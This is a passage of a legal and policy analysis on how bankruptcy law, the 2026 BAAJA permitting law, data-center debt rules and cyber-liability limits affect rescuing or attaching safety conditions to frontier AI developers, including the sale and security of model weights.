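The developer then needs cash. The developer in the section on US law owed cloud companies $6 billion over a year, or about $2 billion for the first 120 days in court. A cloud company cannot end its contract just because the customer has filed for bankruptcy, but it does not have to supply computing power without payment. The developer could save money by no longer training new models and only serving paying customers, which would also pause some of its riskiest work. A lender that expected to own or buy the company might object, because an outdated model would fetch a lower price. If the government made the bankruptcy loan, as it did for GM, it could ask for safety terms in return.

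The value of the model weights depends partly on secrecy, but bidders will want to examine them before they pay. A partner that already has a license can often keep using the model after the company stops honoring the contract, because the Bankruptcy Code protects many intellectual property licensees. Other companies may therefore still have lawful copies of the weights after a buyer pays for them.

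Staff can quit at any time, and their unsold shares may be worthless. The bankruptcy code makes it very hard to pay senior managers a bonus for staying unless they have a real offer from another employer. The rules for ordinary researchers and security engineers are looser. A lender that cared about safety could require the company to pay the people who guard the weights until the sale closes.

Bankruptcy law does not require a judge to weigh AI safety. A sale needs a good business reason, and the company usually has to choose the highest or otherwise best offer. Suppose one buyer offers $3 billion for the model's weights and another offers $2.8 billion with a promise of strong security. The company could argue that the second offer is better because it is less likely to lead to lawsuits or a regulatory fight. Creditors would lose $200 million and would probably object. The government could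 pay them the difference if Congress had provided the money, and this would cost far less than rescuing the company.

In some older cases, courts gave safety a little more weight. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a contaminated site in violation of state laws that protected the public from identified hazards. A state could argue that a developer likewise may not abandon servers that hold dangerous model weights. That argument would be stronger if a state law required a specific level of security, which California's does not. State officials can also keep enforcing safety laws during a bankruptcy, though they generally have to wait with other creditors to collect fines.

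The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe is a precedent for protecting the public in a sale. Many states objected to the sale of customers' genetic data, and the judge appointed an ombudsman to examine the privacy risks. The winning bidder, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, made several privacy commitments. The Bankruptcy Code provides for a privacy ombudsman when a sale could break a company's promises to its customers. Congress could create a similar post for sales of frontier models.

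The government would need an appropriation to buy the weights itself, unless it had already lent against them and could bid that debt instead of cash. If it were a creditor, for example because the developer owed taxes, it could object to another buyer. It could also object through the US Trustee. CFIUS could still block a foreign buyer. Merger review also applies, but the first waiting period in a bankruptcy sale is only 15 days.

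### The permitting law

Covert support helps a company without a contract that could carry conditions. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer put a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), in this category. The Senate passed it 62 to 33, and the House followed in early December, 249 to 176, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). Trump signed it into law on December 3, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026).

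The critics' main complaint concerns the cost of new power lines and substations. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are right that a utility can accept financial assurances instead of cash upfront, but they leave out much of the protection that goes with this rule. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's reading of the September 30 text, explains that before utilities build, they must get assurances or contributions large enough to cover the cost. Utilities cannot pass the extra cost of serving a large data center on to other customers, even if the data center closes early. Pearce (2026), in *Would federal BAAJA permitting reforms require data center developers to pay*, likewise found that developers would owe the money after a shutdown. The senators who wrote the bill proposed amendments in November, so the enacted version may differ in detail.

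The critics' point about shell companies still matters, because a right to collect from a company with no assets is worthless. Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation and the data center fails after paying $10 million. If a bank has guaranteed the other $90 million, the utility can collect from the bank. If the only assurance is a promise from the shell company, the utility loses the $90 million and will probably ask regulators to let it raise other customers' rates. How well those customers are protected will depend on what regulators accept as a reasonable assurance.

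On balance, this part of the law raises data centers' costs. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers could pay $55 billion for transmission, $35 billion more than under the old policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office says this would be over a decade, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The estimate comes from a consultancy whose work the philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported, and it depends on how many data centers companies build. But NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the bill, also accepts in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* that data centers will pay for grid upgrades.

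NRDC's stronger objection is that the law makes data centers faster to build and harder to stop. Builders can fill as much as two acres of streams and wetlands without an individual permit, four times the old limit. Courts will generally have to send a poor environmental review back to the agency without halting the project. Supporters want faster construction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that permitting was holding up more than $1 trillion of approved projects, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped write the bill, expects lower electricity prices, over 100,000 jobs and large cuts in emissions.

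The bill's history also gives little sign that its sponsors meant it as a rescue. The senators had negotiated for years and published their text on September 30, about two weeks before CoreWeave's shares began their long fall. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, had not endorsed the bill by November 9, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*, although NRDC found that the bill included many of the group's main requests.

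The law could also weaken a future government's bargaining position. National Law Review's *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* explains that, under the September text, agencies generally may not revoke or change covered federal permits that were in effect on or after September 16, 2026. To use the exceptions for legal violations, fraud and some urgent harms, an agency has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. A sponsor that wins its case can recover its losses from the delay plus 25% to 50% of what it has spent. If a sponsor had spent $2 billion on a covered data center, the extra award would be $500 million to $1 billion. Officials would therefore find it very risky to threaten a data center's permit to get safety testing from its tenant, though such a threat would have been legally doubtful even before the law.

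The law may also speed up an open rescue. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objects that the law exempts federal loans and loan guarantees from environmental review. The change may be modest, because in 2023 Congress had already exempted loans where the agency had little control over how the borrower used the money.

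### Data-center debt and cyber liability

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer have a better case about financial rules, though the evidence is thinner. They write that in the summer of 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission signaled an exemption from "key regulatory requirements" for certain data-center debt. A signal is weaker than a formal rule, and a later commission could withdraw it. The importance of the exemption depends on which requirements it covers. For example, companies that package loans into securities usually have to keep 5% of the risk. An exemption from that rule would let the seller of a $4 billion package pass on another $200 million of risk.

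Defenders of an exemption can argue that a loan on one data center with a long lease is easier for investors to examine than a pool of thousands of mortgages. Cheaper debt also helps companies finish projects. But it gives those companies a better alternative to a conditional rescue, and it spreads the possible losses among more investors, who may then press for a rescue of their own.

On November 12, 2026, the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents and described this as an update of aging regulations. A request to agencies does not change the law, so Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer overstate it when they call it a new rule that protects developers from damages over incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. A company that suffers such an attack would often sue under state law, and a federal agency usually cannot cancel those claims without authority from Congress.

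A reasonable argument for some protection is that companies share more information about attacks if it cannot be used against them in court. Congress accepted this argument in 2015 when it shielded companies from lawsuits over sharing information on cyber threats. But a broad limit on damages leaves victims with the loss and gives developers less reason to prevent the next attack.

A limit on liability could be valuable to a developer that cannot insure itself against a catastrophe, as Anthropic's filing suggests, and the government could ask for something in return. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear plant operators owe after an accident, but operators must hold a federal license, buy private insurance, and contribute to a shared fund if the damages exceed that insurance. Congress could similarly limit liability only for developers that carried insurance and accepted outside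 testing. Unlike a rescue loan, that offer might attract companies with plenty of cash, including Google and Meta.
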